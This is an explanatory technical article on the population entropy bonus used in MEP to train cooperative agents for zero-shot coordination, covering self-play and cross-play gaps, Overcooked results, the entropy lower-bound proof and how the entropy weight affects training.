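# Population entropy bonuses for training agents that cooperate with unfamiliar partners

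## Why agents trained together fail with new partners

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Two agents that learn a task together usually do it very well as a pair, but each does it badly with any other partner, including people. To fix this common problem, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) introduced the population entropy bonus, an extra reward that a group of agents earns for acting in varied ways. The bonus is part of a method called MEP, described in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*.

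### Self-play and cross-play

In a two-player cooperative game, each time step starts in a state $s$, which includes everything that affects what can happen next, such as where the players stand and what they are holding. Each player takes an action, the game moves to a new state, and both players receive the same reward. A player's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The average total reward when policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ play together is $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$.

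Self-play is the usual way to train for such a game. The agent trains with a copy of itself, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise $J(\pi, \pi)$. In a cooperative game, this tends to find a policy that does well with its own copy, but the training objective doesn't measure how well that policy does with a stranger. Researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for the ability to work with a partner never met before, without further training.

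Cross-play is an easy way to test for this failure. Researchers run the same training program several times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), then pair agents from different runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scoring method, which records the score of every pairing among $S$ runs in an $S \times S$ table. The mean of the diagonal, where each agent meets its own training partner, is the self-play score. The mean of the other cells is the cross-play score. A large difference between the two scores means that the agents depend on having a familiar partner.

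### The lever game

Even in a very small game, agents can score much worse with new partners than with the partners they trained with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two players each pull one of ten levers, once, without talking beforehand. If they pull the same lever, they get its payoff. Otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a payoff of 1.0 and one has a payoff of 0.9.

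Take self-play first. Two copies that both pull the same 1.0 lever cannot do any better, so training ends there, with a self-play score of 1.0. Which of the nine levers it is depends on the seed, because they all pay the same and carry no labels. Now pair an agent from one run with an agent from another. Whatever lever the first one pulls, the second pulls the same lever with probability 1/9, so

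$$\text{cross-play score} = \tfrac{1}{9} \times 1.0 + \tfrac{8}{9} \times 0 \approx 0.11.$$

The gap is 0.89. Two strangers who both pulled the odd lever would get 0.9, about eight times what self-play agents get with strangers. Both could find it, since it is the only lever that the rules distinguish from the others. Self-play never settles on it because matching on any other lever gives 1.0. When Hu and colleagues trained agents on this game with 30 seeds, the self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed with agents from other runs.

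Each of the nine levers is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) takes the term from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it to mean a self-sustaining pattern of behavior that settles a coordination problem among alternatives. Driving on the left, for example, works as well as driving on the right, provided everyone does it.

Agents develop more conventions in larger games. Hu and colleagues also trained agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give hints under strict rules. Agents trained with a strong self-play method of the time scored 23.97 out of 25 with their own partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs, which also differed in network design. In one pairing, an agent used a certain colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it as an instruction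 to play the second.

### Overcooked

Most work on the entropy bonus uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks move around a grid kitchen. At each step, a cook has six possible actions: move up, down, left or right, stand still, or interact with the tile in front. The cooks must put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps.

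There are five standard layouts. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play agents on each of them and measured both scores:

| Layout | What it asks of the two cooks | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Keep out of each other's way in a small shared room | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Work in separate rooms, one handier for onions and the other for delivery | 278 | 278 |
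| Coordination Ring | Go round a narrow loop in the same direction | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | Pass onions and dishes to a partner who alone can cook and deliver | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them round a long loop | 163 | 59 |

On Counter Circuit, the average falls from about eight soups to three, and most mixed pairs play poorly or fail completely. Such failures can arise because the kitchen is a ring, where two agents circling in opposite directions block each other. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares what independently trained agents do there when holding an onion in the bottom left corner. Some go up, which starts a clockwise lap, and others go right, which starts a counterclockwise one.

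Carroll and colleagues saw the failure that later papers often cite in the Asymmetric Advantages layout, even though the table shows no gap there. Their self-play agents used only the top pot, while people use both. When a person started to fill the bottom pot, the agent waited for soup from the top one, where nobody was making any.

The agent encountered different states than in training, although the kitchen, rules and reward were the same. Training adjusts a policy in the states it visits, and in self-play those are the states that the agent and its copy bring about. If neither ever uses the bottom pot, the state "partner busy at the bottom pot, top pot short of onions" never occurs in training, and the policy's action probabilities there are whatever happens to carry over from other states. This difference between the situations of training and use is called distributional shift, and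 here the new partner causes it. Zhao and colleagues motivate their method with the same example.

Programs that learn chess or Go by self-play have less trouble when they meet people, and Carroll and colleagues explain why. If a competitive agent plans for its opponent's strongest reply and expects 3 points, a mistake by the human may raise its score to 7. In a cooperative game, the agent assumes its partner will play well. In their example, it picks the branch that would yield 8 points with the right reply, but the human replies differently and the team gets 1, the worst outcome available.

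### How good the evidence is

Carroll and colleagues based their explanation of the two pots on games they watched, and they call it speculation. Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence from robotics in *When Will You Hand It Over?* They trained a simulated humanoid robot to take a parcel from a partner that learned alongside it. In two training runs, the robot completed 95% and 90% of handovers with that partner, but about 31% with unfamiliar scripted partners. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. When the robot's own partner started one second late but otherwise behaved as before, success fell from 95% to 6% in one run and from 87% to 34% in the other. Because the two shared a reward, the partner had always started immediately, and the robot had learned to reach for the parcel at a fixed moment.

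In the same experiment, the robot still completed 96% and 80% of handovers with the partner from the other training run. Both runs had learned the same convention, starting immediately, so pairing their agents could not reveal it. Something similar probably explains why Asymmetric Advantages showed no gap. Cross-play between seeds detects only the conventions that differ between seeds. Wolski and colleagues did find it a good proxy for one harder test. They used one training method and one card game, Yokai, and varied the details of the code as independent programmers might. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 together, against 4.89 for agents from the same version. But people differ from trained agents in other ways, so a high cross-play score is weaker evidence for a method than a low score is against it.

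Some methods reduce this failure. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that agents trained by self-play on many versions of a task cooperate better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on one, although Zhang and colleagues found that such agents still do worse with new partners in a simple foraging game. Large language models that write policies as computer programs can reduce the failure further. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) report that on one layout of a harder successor to the cooking game, programs by the model GPT-6 Astra scored 198 in self-play and 191 in cross-play, while ordinary self-play agents scored 172 and 36. The model tested its programs only in self-play, but its instructions asked for policies that would work with independently made partners, which is not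 an aim of ordinary self-play.

### Training against a population

Carroll and colleagues tried to fix this by fitting a network to recorded human games and training an agent with that network as its partner. In a study with 60 participants, this agent outscored the self-play agent (p = .01), but the difference fell just short of significance (p = .06) when the researchers included games they had dropped as uncooperative. They guess that people narrowed the gap by working out how the self-play agent played and adapting to it. Their method also requires recordings of people doing the task.

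The alternative is to manufacture the variety, in two stages. First, train a population of $K$ partners, $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, that play in different ways, and freeze them so that they learn nothing further. Second, train one final agent $\pi_A$ against all of them. In the formulation of Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, the final agent maximises its average score over the population:

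$$\max_{\pi_A} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi_A, \pi_k).$$

The partners are frozen so that only the final agent adapts. If they kept learning, they would adapt to the final agent too, and the group could again settle into a private convention.

The lever game shows a limit of population training. Against partners spread evenly over the nine 1.0 levers, a final agent that plays once earns 0.11 on average whichever of those levers it pulls, and training cannot improve on that. Hu and colleagues make this point about several approaches they had tried without success in Hanabi, including a population of agents. But if the same pair plays repeatedly and can see which levers are pulled, the final agent can copy its partner's last pull and earn 1.0 from the second round on. Population training can help when the partner's early moves reveal its convention and enough of the game remains to use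 that information. A 400-step game of Overcooked meets both conditions, since a cook's direction round the ring is visible after a step or two.

The simplest version of the recipe is fictitious co-play (FCP), from Strouse, McKee and colleagues' *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seed and kept three snapshots of each: the untrained network, the network at half its final reward, and the finished network. This produced 96 frozen partners from 32 training runs. The seeds are meant to supply different conventions, and the snapshots different levels of skill. In the 2021 study, FCP had the highest team scores with 114 human participants, who also preferred it to the other agents as a partner. Zhang and colleagues' newer method has since outscored both FCP and MEP in a study with 73 participants.

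A large population can still contain only one way of doing the job, and different random seeds are a weak source of variety. When Strouse and colleagues left out the early snapshots and kept only the 32 finished agents, deliveries with a human proxy (a model that imitates recorded human play) fell from 10.6 to 4.7 a game. Snapshots don't always help either. Khoshnazar and colleagues trained their robot partly against up to eight earlier versions of its partner, but it still learned the brittle timing because every version started at once. In Teiletche and colleagues' Overcooked tests, final agents trained by the FCP recipe put no onions in pots when they played with four unfamiliar scripted partners.

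### Entropy and divergence

Zhao and colleagues therefore reward the partners for variety directly, which requires a way to measure it. They build on two standard quantities.

Entropy measures how random a single policy is in a given state:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Suppose a cook with an onion goes to the top pot with probability 0.9 and to the bottom pot with probability 0.1. With natural logarithms, the entropy of this choice is $-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.33$. It would be 0 if the cook always used the same pot, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for two options, if both pots were equally likely. The maximum for Overcooked's six actions is $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$.

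Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two policies in the same state:

$$D_{KL}(p, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Let $p$ be the policy of the cook who chooses between the two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and let $q$ be the coin-tosser's policy. Then $D_{KL}(p, q) = 0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical. It also depends on their order, since $D_{KL}(q, p) \approx 0.51$. It has no upper bound, because it can grow without limit as $q$'s probability of taking an action that $p$ takes often approaches zero.

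The bonus applies only in the first stage. Each partner still trains in self-play, but its reward at every step is now the task reward plus a weight, $\alpha$, times a term based on the entropy of the population's average policy. The partners are then frozen as before, and the final agent trains against them without the bonus.

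## What the population entropy bonus rewards

A population's average policy gives each action the mean of the probabilities that the partners give it. If one of two cooks always turns left at a junction and the other always turns right, the average policy gives each turn a probability of one half. The bonus rewards the entropy of this average policy, which is high when the partners do different things but can be just as high when they all choose at random in the same way.

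Zhao and colleagues used a measure based on the average policy because they found a more natural measure of variety awkward to use as a reward. The replacement can never exceed the original measure, but it doesn't share the original's preference for difference over randomness.

### Population diversity

The measure they started from is population diversity. For partners $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ in state $s$, it is

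$$PD(s) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} H(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)) + \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} D_{KL}(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s), \pi_j(\cdot \mid s)).$$

The first term is the partners' average individual entropy, which measures how randomly they act. Zhao and colleagues took it from single-agent learning, where researchers often add an agent's entropy to its reward so that it keeps trying new actions. The second term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over all ordered pairs of partners, which measures how much they differ. The sum also includes each partner paired with itself, which adds zero.

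One of the two faults that Zhao and colleagues name is the amount of computation. The number of pairs grows with the square of the population, so five partners require computing 20 divergences at every step and ten require 90.

The other fault is that the divergence has no upper limit. Suppose two cooks each prefer a different pot. If each uses its favourite 90% of the time, their population diversity is 1.20, in natural logarithms. At 99% it is 2.31, and at 99.9% it is 3.45. Someone watching would struggle to tell the 99% cooks from the 99.9% cooks, but the second pair's diversity is about 50% higher. If each cook always uses its own pot, the diversity is infinite. Zhao and colleagues warn that training on such a reward may not converge.

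### The lower bound

Their replacement is population entropy, the entropy of the average policy:

$$PE(s) = H(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)), \qquad \bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

Unlike population diversity, population entropy has an upper limit, which is 1.79 for Overcooked's six actions. Zhao and colleagues prove that population entropy never exceeds population diversity. Their proof has four steps, written here without the state $s$.

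1. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so each divergence splits in two:

$$D_{KL}(\pi_i, \pi_j) = -\sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \pi_j(a) - H(\pi_i).$$

2. Averaged over all pairs, the $-H(\pi_i)$ parts cancel the first term of population diversity. This leaves

$$PD = -\frac{1}{K^2} \sum_i \sum_j \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \pi_j(a).$$

3. The index $i$ now appears only in $\pi_i(a)$, and the average of $\pi_i(a)$ over all partners is $\bar\pi(a)$. Therefore

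$$PD = -\sum_a \bar\pi(a) \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_j \log \pi_j(a).$$

4. The average of several logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. This is Jensen's inequality for the logarithm. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the average logarithm is $-1.20$, while the logarithm of their average, 0.5, is $-0.69$. With the minus sign in front, the inequality turns round:

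$$PD \;\ge\; -\sum_a \bar\pi(a) \log \bar\pi(a) = PE.$$

The third step also weakens the objection that population diversity is slow to compute. It expresses population diversity through two averages over the partners, without comparing pairs, so a program can compute it in time proportional to $K$, as with population entropy. The important flaw in population diversity is that it has no upper limit.

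Subtracting the last line from the one before it gives the exact gap:

$$PD - PE = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} D_{KL}(\bar\pi, \pi_j).$$

The gap is zero, and the bound exact, only when all the partners have the same policy. The gap grows without limit as any partner's probability of an action that others take approaches zero, so the bound is loosest when partners consistently choose different actions in the same situation. Raising population entropy guarantees a minimum level of population diversity, but identical partners that act at random can reach that minimum.

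### Randomness and difference

Population entropy itself also splits into two parts. Since $\bar\pi$ is an average over partners,

$$H(\bar\pi) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_i \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \bar\pi(a) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K} \sum_i H(\pi_i)}_{\text{average individual entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K} \sum_i D_{KL}(\pi_i, \bar\pi)}_{\text{Jensen–Shannon divergence}}.$$

The first part is the same as in population diversity. The second part, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the partners' policies are from their average policy. It is zero if all partners have the same policy, however random that policy is. Teiletche and colleagues write the bonus in this form and note that it rewards randomness within a partner as well as disagreement between partners.

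The average pairwise divergence is the divergence of the partners from the average policy plus the divergence of the average policy from the partners. Population entropy keeps only the first term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the bound discards the second. The first term cannot exceed $\ln K$, because each partner contributes a $1/K$ share of the average policy and $\bar\pi(a)$ is therefore at least $\pi_i(a)/K$. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) gives the general rule for mixtures with unequal weights.

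With two cooks and two pots, the calculation fits in a table:

| The two cooks | Average individual entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Population entropy | Population diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always use the same pot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both choose at random, 50/50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Opposite preferences, 90/10 and 10/90 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| Each always uses a different pot | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | Infinite |

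The last three pairs all reach the maximum population entropy, $\ln 2$, so two identical cooks who toss a coin get the same bonus as two cooks with opposite, fixed habits. Population diversity would have ranked the three pairs by how much the cooks differ.

The final agent needs partners that differ from one another. Suppose the same pair plays many rounds of the lever game, without the odd lever. Nine partners that each stick to a different lever have a population entropy of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, all of it Jensen–Shannon divergence. A final agent trained with them can learn to copy its partner's last pull. Nine identical partners that pull a lever at random each round also have a population entropy of 2.20, but their last pull doesn't help predict the next one, so the final agent has no reason to learn to copy it.

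In Overcooked, the bonus even rewards randomness slightly more than differences between partners. If five partners each always take a different action, their Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, which is also their population entropy. Five identical partners that choose uniformly among the six actions have zero divergence but a population entropy of $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$.

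De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents*, train $m$ agents in $m$ copies of a simulator so that their pooled data cover as many states as possible. They measure coverage by the entropy of the pooled states, which also splits into individual entropy and divergence. The agents can all roam widely, or each can keep to its own region, which adds $\ln m$ to the average individual entropy if the regions don't overlap. De Paola and colleagues prefer separate regions because the pooled data then stabilise after fewer samples, but the data can be equally varied either way. The choice matters more for a partner population, because the final agent meets only one partner at a time.

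An easy remedy is to reward only the second part, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022) do this in *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution*, so a population of clones gets no bonus for acting at random. Their method also changes how agents and partners train together, so its scores don't isolate the effect of changing the bonus. Dropping individual entropy also removes an incentive for each partner to explore, which Zhao and colleagues included deliberately.

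### The reward at each step

Training needs a number at every time step. Entropy is the average of $-\log \bar\pi(a \mid s)$ over actions drawn from $\bar\pi$, so the value for a single action can serve as a sample of it. In the algorithm that Zhao and colleagues published, training repeats the following loop:

1. Pick one of the $K$ partners at random.
2. Let it play a whole game with a copy of itself.
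3. At each step, compute the probability that every partner in the population gives to the action just taken, and average these to get $\bar\pi(a \mid s)$.
4. Replace the task reward $R$ with $R - \alpha \log \bar\pi(a \mid s)$.
5. Update the chosen partner's policy to increase the total.

An action that is rare in the population pays well, and an action that every partner always takes pays nothing. Zhao and colleagues use five partners and, on most layouts, a weight of $\alpha = 0.01$. If some of the five always take a certain action in the current state and the rest never do, the payments are:

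| Partners that take the action | Bonus per step, before weighting | Total over 400 steps at $\alpha = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.609 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.916 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.511 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.223 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

A partner that did something unique at every step of a game would therefore collect about 6.4 points, a third of the value of one soup. Five clones choosing actions uniformly at random would each collect about 7.2.

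The bonus goes mainly to the partner that stands out. Suppose four cooks go up in a certain state and the fifth goes right. The population entropy there is 0.50, but the fifth cook earns 1.61 for its move and each of the others earns 0.22. The average of the five payments is again 0.50. More generally, a partner's expected bonus in a state is

$$-\sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \bar\pi(a) = H(\pi_i) + D_{KL}(\pi_i, \bar\pi),$$

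its own entropy plus its divergence from the average. Baram and colleagues, who derive a similar bonus for a single agent made of several policies, point out that the bonus for an action fades if other policies already explore it.

The bonus for each action shifts during training because $\bar\pi$ includes the policy being trained, but in any one state this shift doesn't affect the derivative of the entropy. The derivative has one term that treats the bonus as fixed and another equal to minus the sum of the changes in all the probabilities. The second term is zero because probabilities always add up to one.

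The bonus formula also does nothing to separate partners that are already identical. They all receive the same rewards, so only chance can make them diverge. Baram and colleagues see a similar risk that the policies in their own method may converge to a single policy, and they suggest training each part on different data. Zhao and colleagues' partners are separate policies that learn from separate games, which creates chance differences that the bonus can then enlarge.

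The bonus for a single step has no upper limit, even though population entropy does. If one of five partners takes an action once in a thousand times and the others never do, the bonus for that action is 8.5 before weighting. Such actions are so rare that they hardly affect the average, but the occasional large bonuses add noise to training. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) uses the same per-step bonus for teams of two and three agents and sets a minimum value for the probability, which caps the bonus.

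A well-trained population should act at random mostly where it does little harm, for example while the cooks wait 20 steps for a soup. A pair that scores 200 points in 400 steps averages half a point per step. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the bonus averages at most 0.018 points per step, so randomness that wastes even one step in 25 loses more reward than the bonus adds. The task reward also discourages random play where partners rely on a convention. In the lever game, a partner that pulls levers at random scores 0.11 with its own copy, compared with 1.0 for a partner that always pulls the same lever.

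At this weight, the bonus largely affects the choice among ways of playing that score about equally well. These include rival conventions, but also aimless movement beside the pot. In a trained population, Zhao and colleagues saw more variety among the pairs of cooks and also more randomness, including a cook that left an onion in a random spot. They also report that population entropy tends to rise with $\alpha$, but this figure is the total, so it doesn't show which of the two parts grew.

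### One partner per game

Zhao and colleagues state their objective as if the average policy itself were playing:

$$J(\bar\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi} \Big[ \sum_t \big( R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha \, PE(s_t) \big) \Big].$$

They then say that, because $\bar\pi$ is an average, training can optimise this objective by sampling partners uniformly. But their algorithm samples a partner once per game, whereas an agent that followed $\bar\pi$ would in effect draw a new partner at every step. Baram and colleagues call the first case an episodic mixture and the second a step mixture.

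The average policy can behave very differently from the individual partners. On a ring of ten squares, a partner that always walks clockwise and one that always walks counterclockwise each reach the opposite square in five steps. An agent following their average policy would choose either direction with equal probability at every square and need 25 steps on average. In the lever game, two copies of a partner that always pulls the same lever always match, but two players who each draw from the average policy seldom do.

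So the formula, read literally, would penalise a population for containing rival conventions. The algorithm doesn't, because each partner plays only with its own copy. Teiletche and colleagues write the objective in a form that fits the algorithm better. Apart from a discount on later rewards, it is

$$\max_{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{(\pi_k, \pi_k)} \Big[ \sum_t \big( R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha \, PE(s_t) \big) \Big].$$

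Here each partner earns its task reward in self-play, and only the entropy term depends on the whole population. This departs from the stated objective, but it helps because each partner can keep a coherent convention of its own, and the final agent should encounter partners like that.

It does leave the entropy term slightly wrong. If one partner plays each game, the actions that occur in a state come only from the partners that reach it. *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (2019) makes this point about mixtures in general, where the mixture acts like policy $z$ in state $s$ with probability $p(z \mid s)$, which depends on the state. The population's $\bar\pi$ instead gives every partner the same weight in every state. This is right at the start of a game, which all partners reach equally often. But if only one of five partners visits a corner of the kitchen, all the actions that occur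 there are that partner's, while the other four still make up four fifths of the average.

### Partners that visit different states

A larger problem is that the bonus counts those absent partners' probabilities in states they never visit. Training does not directly shape these probabilities, so odd ones can persist. For example, a cook that puts an onion in the top pot in the usual way may earn a bonus merely because partners that never go there have odd probabilities in that state.

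The bonus can also undervalue a real difference in where partners go. Suppose two cooks follow the rule "keep going the way you are going" round a ring and differ only in their first step. One then walks clockwise for the whole game and the other counterclockwise, which is the kind of convention that a final agent must learn to recognise. But the cooks would do the same thing in every state except the first, so a population of these two earns $\ln 2$ only once, or 0.007 points at $\alpha = 0.01$. Two cooks that walk the same way round but have different habits while a soup cooks, one standing still and the other pushing against a counter, earn $\ln 2$ at each of the 20 waiting steps. This pointless difference therefore earns 0.14 points, 20 times as much as the useful one.

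Measures of this type compare two policies' action probabilities in each state, then average the result over some distribution of states. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) sets out this common form and describes a football game in which one idle player far from the ball takes arbitrary actions. The team's diversity score can then be high even though its strategy stays the same.

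They also compare three routes between opposite corners of a small grid. Two zigzag close to the diagonal, and the third follows the edge. People would call the two diagonal routes similar, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite both between those two and between a diagonal route and the edge route. By one of their action-based scores, the diagonal routes differ from each other four times as much (1/2) as a diagonal route differs from the edge route (1/8). A score based on the distance between the states visited matches intuition better, giving 5.7 for the two diagonal routes and 11.3 for a diagonal route and the edge route.

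Rewarding the Jensen–Shannon divergence alone would not solve this, because fixed but pointless differences still count fully towards it. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) attributes the weakness to statistical measures of this kind ignoring the task reward, so that two routes to the same pot can count as two strategies. However, Fu and colleagues constructed their examples to expose the weakness, and the examples don't establish how often it harms a trained population.

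Zhang and colleagues provide a measurement of how much trained partners differ. For each method, they took eight partners, pooled the states from their self-play games, and computed the action probabilities of all eight in every pooled state. They then averaged the Jensen–Shannon divergence over these states, which leaves individual randomness out. They also looked for the two most similar partners in each population. The table compares MEP with FCP, which has no diversity bonus:

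| Layout | FCP, all partners | MEP, all partners | FCP, closest pair | MEP, closest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0.261 | 0.336 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.242 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.384 | 0.409 | 0.152 | 0.124 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.281 | 0.200 | 0.112 | 0.005 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.377 | 0.366 | 0.137 | 0.136 |
| Average | 0.309 | 0.336 | | |

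On average, the MEP partners differ from one another about 9% more than the FCP partners do. The increase is clear on Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, and small or absent elsewhere. A method that trains partners to be incompatible with one another averaged 0.429, so the MEP partners could have differed more.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the states are pooled across partners. Each partner's probabilities count even in states that only the other seven visit, so part of every figure may reflect untrained behaviour, including the 0.309 for partners trained without a bonus. The result might also change with a different entropy weight. Still, it is the most direct evidence on whether the bonus makes partners behave differently from each other or only more randomly, and it suggests that the difference between partners is modest.

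On Forced Coordination, the MEP partners differ less than the FCP partners, and two of the MEP partners are almost identical, with a divergence of 0.005. This can happen because population entropy depends only on the average policy. It can be high even when two partners are duplicates, as long as the other partners or randomness in the partners' actions keep the average spread out.

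## Training the partners and setting the entropy weight

Training a population with the entropy bonus requires choosing α, the weight of the bonus relative to the task reward. The bonus has little effect if α is too low, and the partners may never learn the task if it is too high. Zhao and colleagues tried eight weights between 0 and 0.05 on each Overcooked layout, and the weight they chose for one layout stopped the partners on another from learning anything.

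### The training loop in practice

At the start, the five partners choose among the six actions almost at random. The program picks one partner, which plays both cooks for 40,000 steps, or 100 games. Only this partner learns during its turn.

The partner learns from these games by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. Zhao and colleagues set a tight limit of 5%, so an update gains nothing by raising an action's probability from 0.20 to more than 0.21. Zhang and colleagues allow 20% when they train their own final agents. Small changes may suit this population because each partner's bonus depends on the others, so a sudden change in one partner alters the rewards of all five.

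PPO also credits an action for later rewards. With Zhao and colleagues' settings, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its value. A partner can therefore raise its bonus by doing something unusual now or by moving into situations where the population's choices vary more.

The program then picks a partner again. Each partner trains for 11 million steps in all, or about 275 turns and 27,500 games. During the first 5 million steps, the partners also earn points for useful intermediate actions, such as putting an onion in a pot. These points gradually shrink to zero. They help because partners that act at random hardly ever complete a soup.

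Zhao and colleagues save three versions of each of their five partners (a beginner, a middle one and the best), so the final agent trains with 15 partners. FCP saves snapshots in the same way. The bonus applies only to the five partners as they learn, so it doesn't make the saved versions of one partner differ from each other. The five beginners are probably much alike, since they all started out nearly random.

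Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, change the loop by training MEP partners one after another. If the average covers only the partners trained so far, the first partner's bonus rewards only randomness. The second can earn up to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per step, before weighting, for always taking an action that the first never takes. The fifth can earn $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ for an action that none of the first four take. Training should be more stable because each new partner has a fixed set of behaviors to avoid, but the early partners can't move away from the later ones.

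Loo and colleagues' paper prints the bonus with the wrong sign. It gives the reward as $r + \alpha \log \bar\pi$, which would penalise rare actions. The correct form is $r - \alpha \log \bar\pi$.

### Results at the published weights

For each weight, Zhao and colleagues recorded the best self-play score during training and the population entropy at that point. They settled on $\alpha = 0.01$ for four layouts and 0.04 for Forced Coordination. The table compares these weights with training without the bonus:

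| Layout | α | Score without bonus | Score with bonus | Entropy without bonus | Entropy with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0.01 | 196.8 | 183.7 | 0.971 | 1.057 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.01 | 164.1 | 151.8 | 1.120 | 1.139 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.01 | 183.4 | 167.8 | 0.878 | 0.840 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.04 | 149.4 | 81.0 | 0.970 | 1.460 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.01 | 129.0 | 136.5 | 0.988 | 1.151 |

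At a weight of 0.01, the bonus has a small effect. Entropy rises by 9% on Cramped Room, 16% on Counter Circuit and 2% on Asymmetric Advantages, and falls by 4% on Coordination Ring. The drop on Coordination Ring counts against the method, because that is one of the layouts where rival conventions matter most. The partners also score 7% to 9% lower on three of the four layouts.

Populations trained without the bonus still have between 49% and 63% of the maximum entropy for six actions, $\ln 6 \approx 1.792$, because entropy starts near the maximum and falls as the partners learn which actions work. The bonus slows the fall. Zhao and colleagues report that in training curves from Asymmetric Advantages, entropy settles at a higher level with the bonus and the score "does not decrease much". In the table, however, the rise on that layout is only 0.019. The curves and the table may differ because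 the table gives entropy when the score was best, which need not be at the end of training.

The figures are also noisy. For weights from 0.001 to 0.02, entropy is higher than without the bonus in 13 of 20 cases, which is not much better than chance. For weights from 0.03 to 0.05, it is higher in 14 of 15. Zhao and colleagues correctly conclude that entropy tends to rise with α, but the evidence comes mostly from weights they didn't use on four of the five layouts. The partners' scores vary too. On Counter Circuit, they are 118.0 at a weight of 0.001, 119.2 at 0.005 and 136.5 at 0.01, so the apparent gain at 0.01 over training without the bonus (129.0) could easily be luck.

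Forced Coordination is the exception, because a weight of 0.04 raises entropy there by half but cuts the partners' score by almost half. At 0.01, the partners would have kept their full score (151.2) with an entropy of 1.079. Weak partners can still be useful for training, and FCP deliberately includes half-trained ones, but the final agent on this layout trains with a much less competent population than those on the other layouts.

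Zhang and colleagues' average divergences, 0.309 for FCP and 0.336 for MEP, roughly indicate how much of this entropy comes from differences between partners. Zhao and colleagues' average entropy over the five layouts is 0.985 without the bonus and 1.129 at the weights they chose. Differences between partners therefore seem to account for about 30% of population entropy with or without the bonus, but only about a fifth of the increase. These proportions are a guess, because the two groups trained separate populations of different sizes and averaged over different states. Still, they give no reason to assume that a rise in entropy comes mainly from new conventions.

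### When the weight is too high

The full range of weights shows how suddenly training can fail. Each cell below gives the best self-play score, followed by the population entropy:

| α | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196.8 / 0.971 | 149.4 / 0.970 | 129.0 / 0.988 |
| 0.01 | 183.7 / 1.057 | 151.2 / 1.079 | 136.5 / 1.151 |
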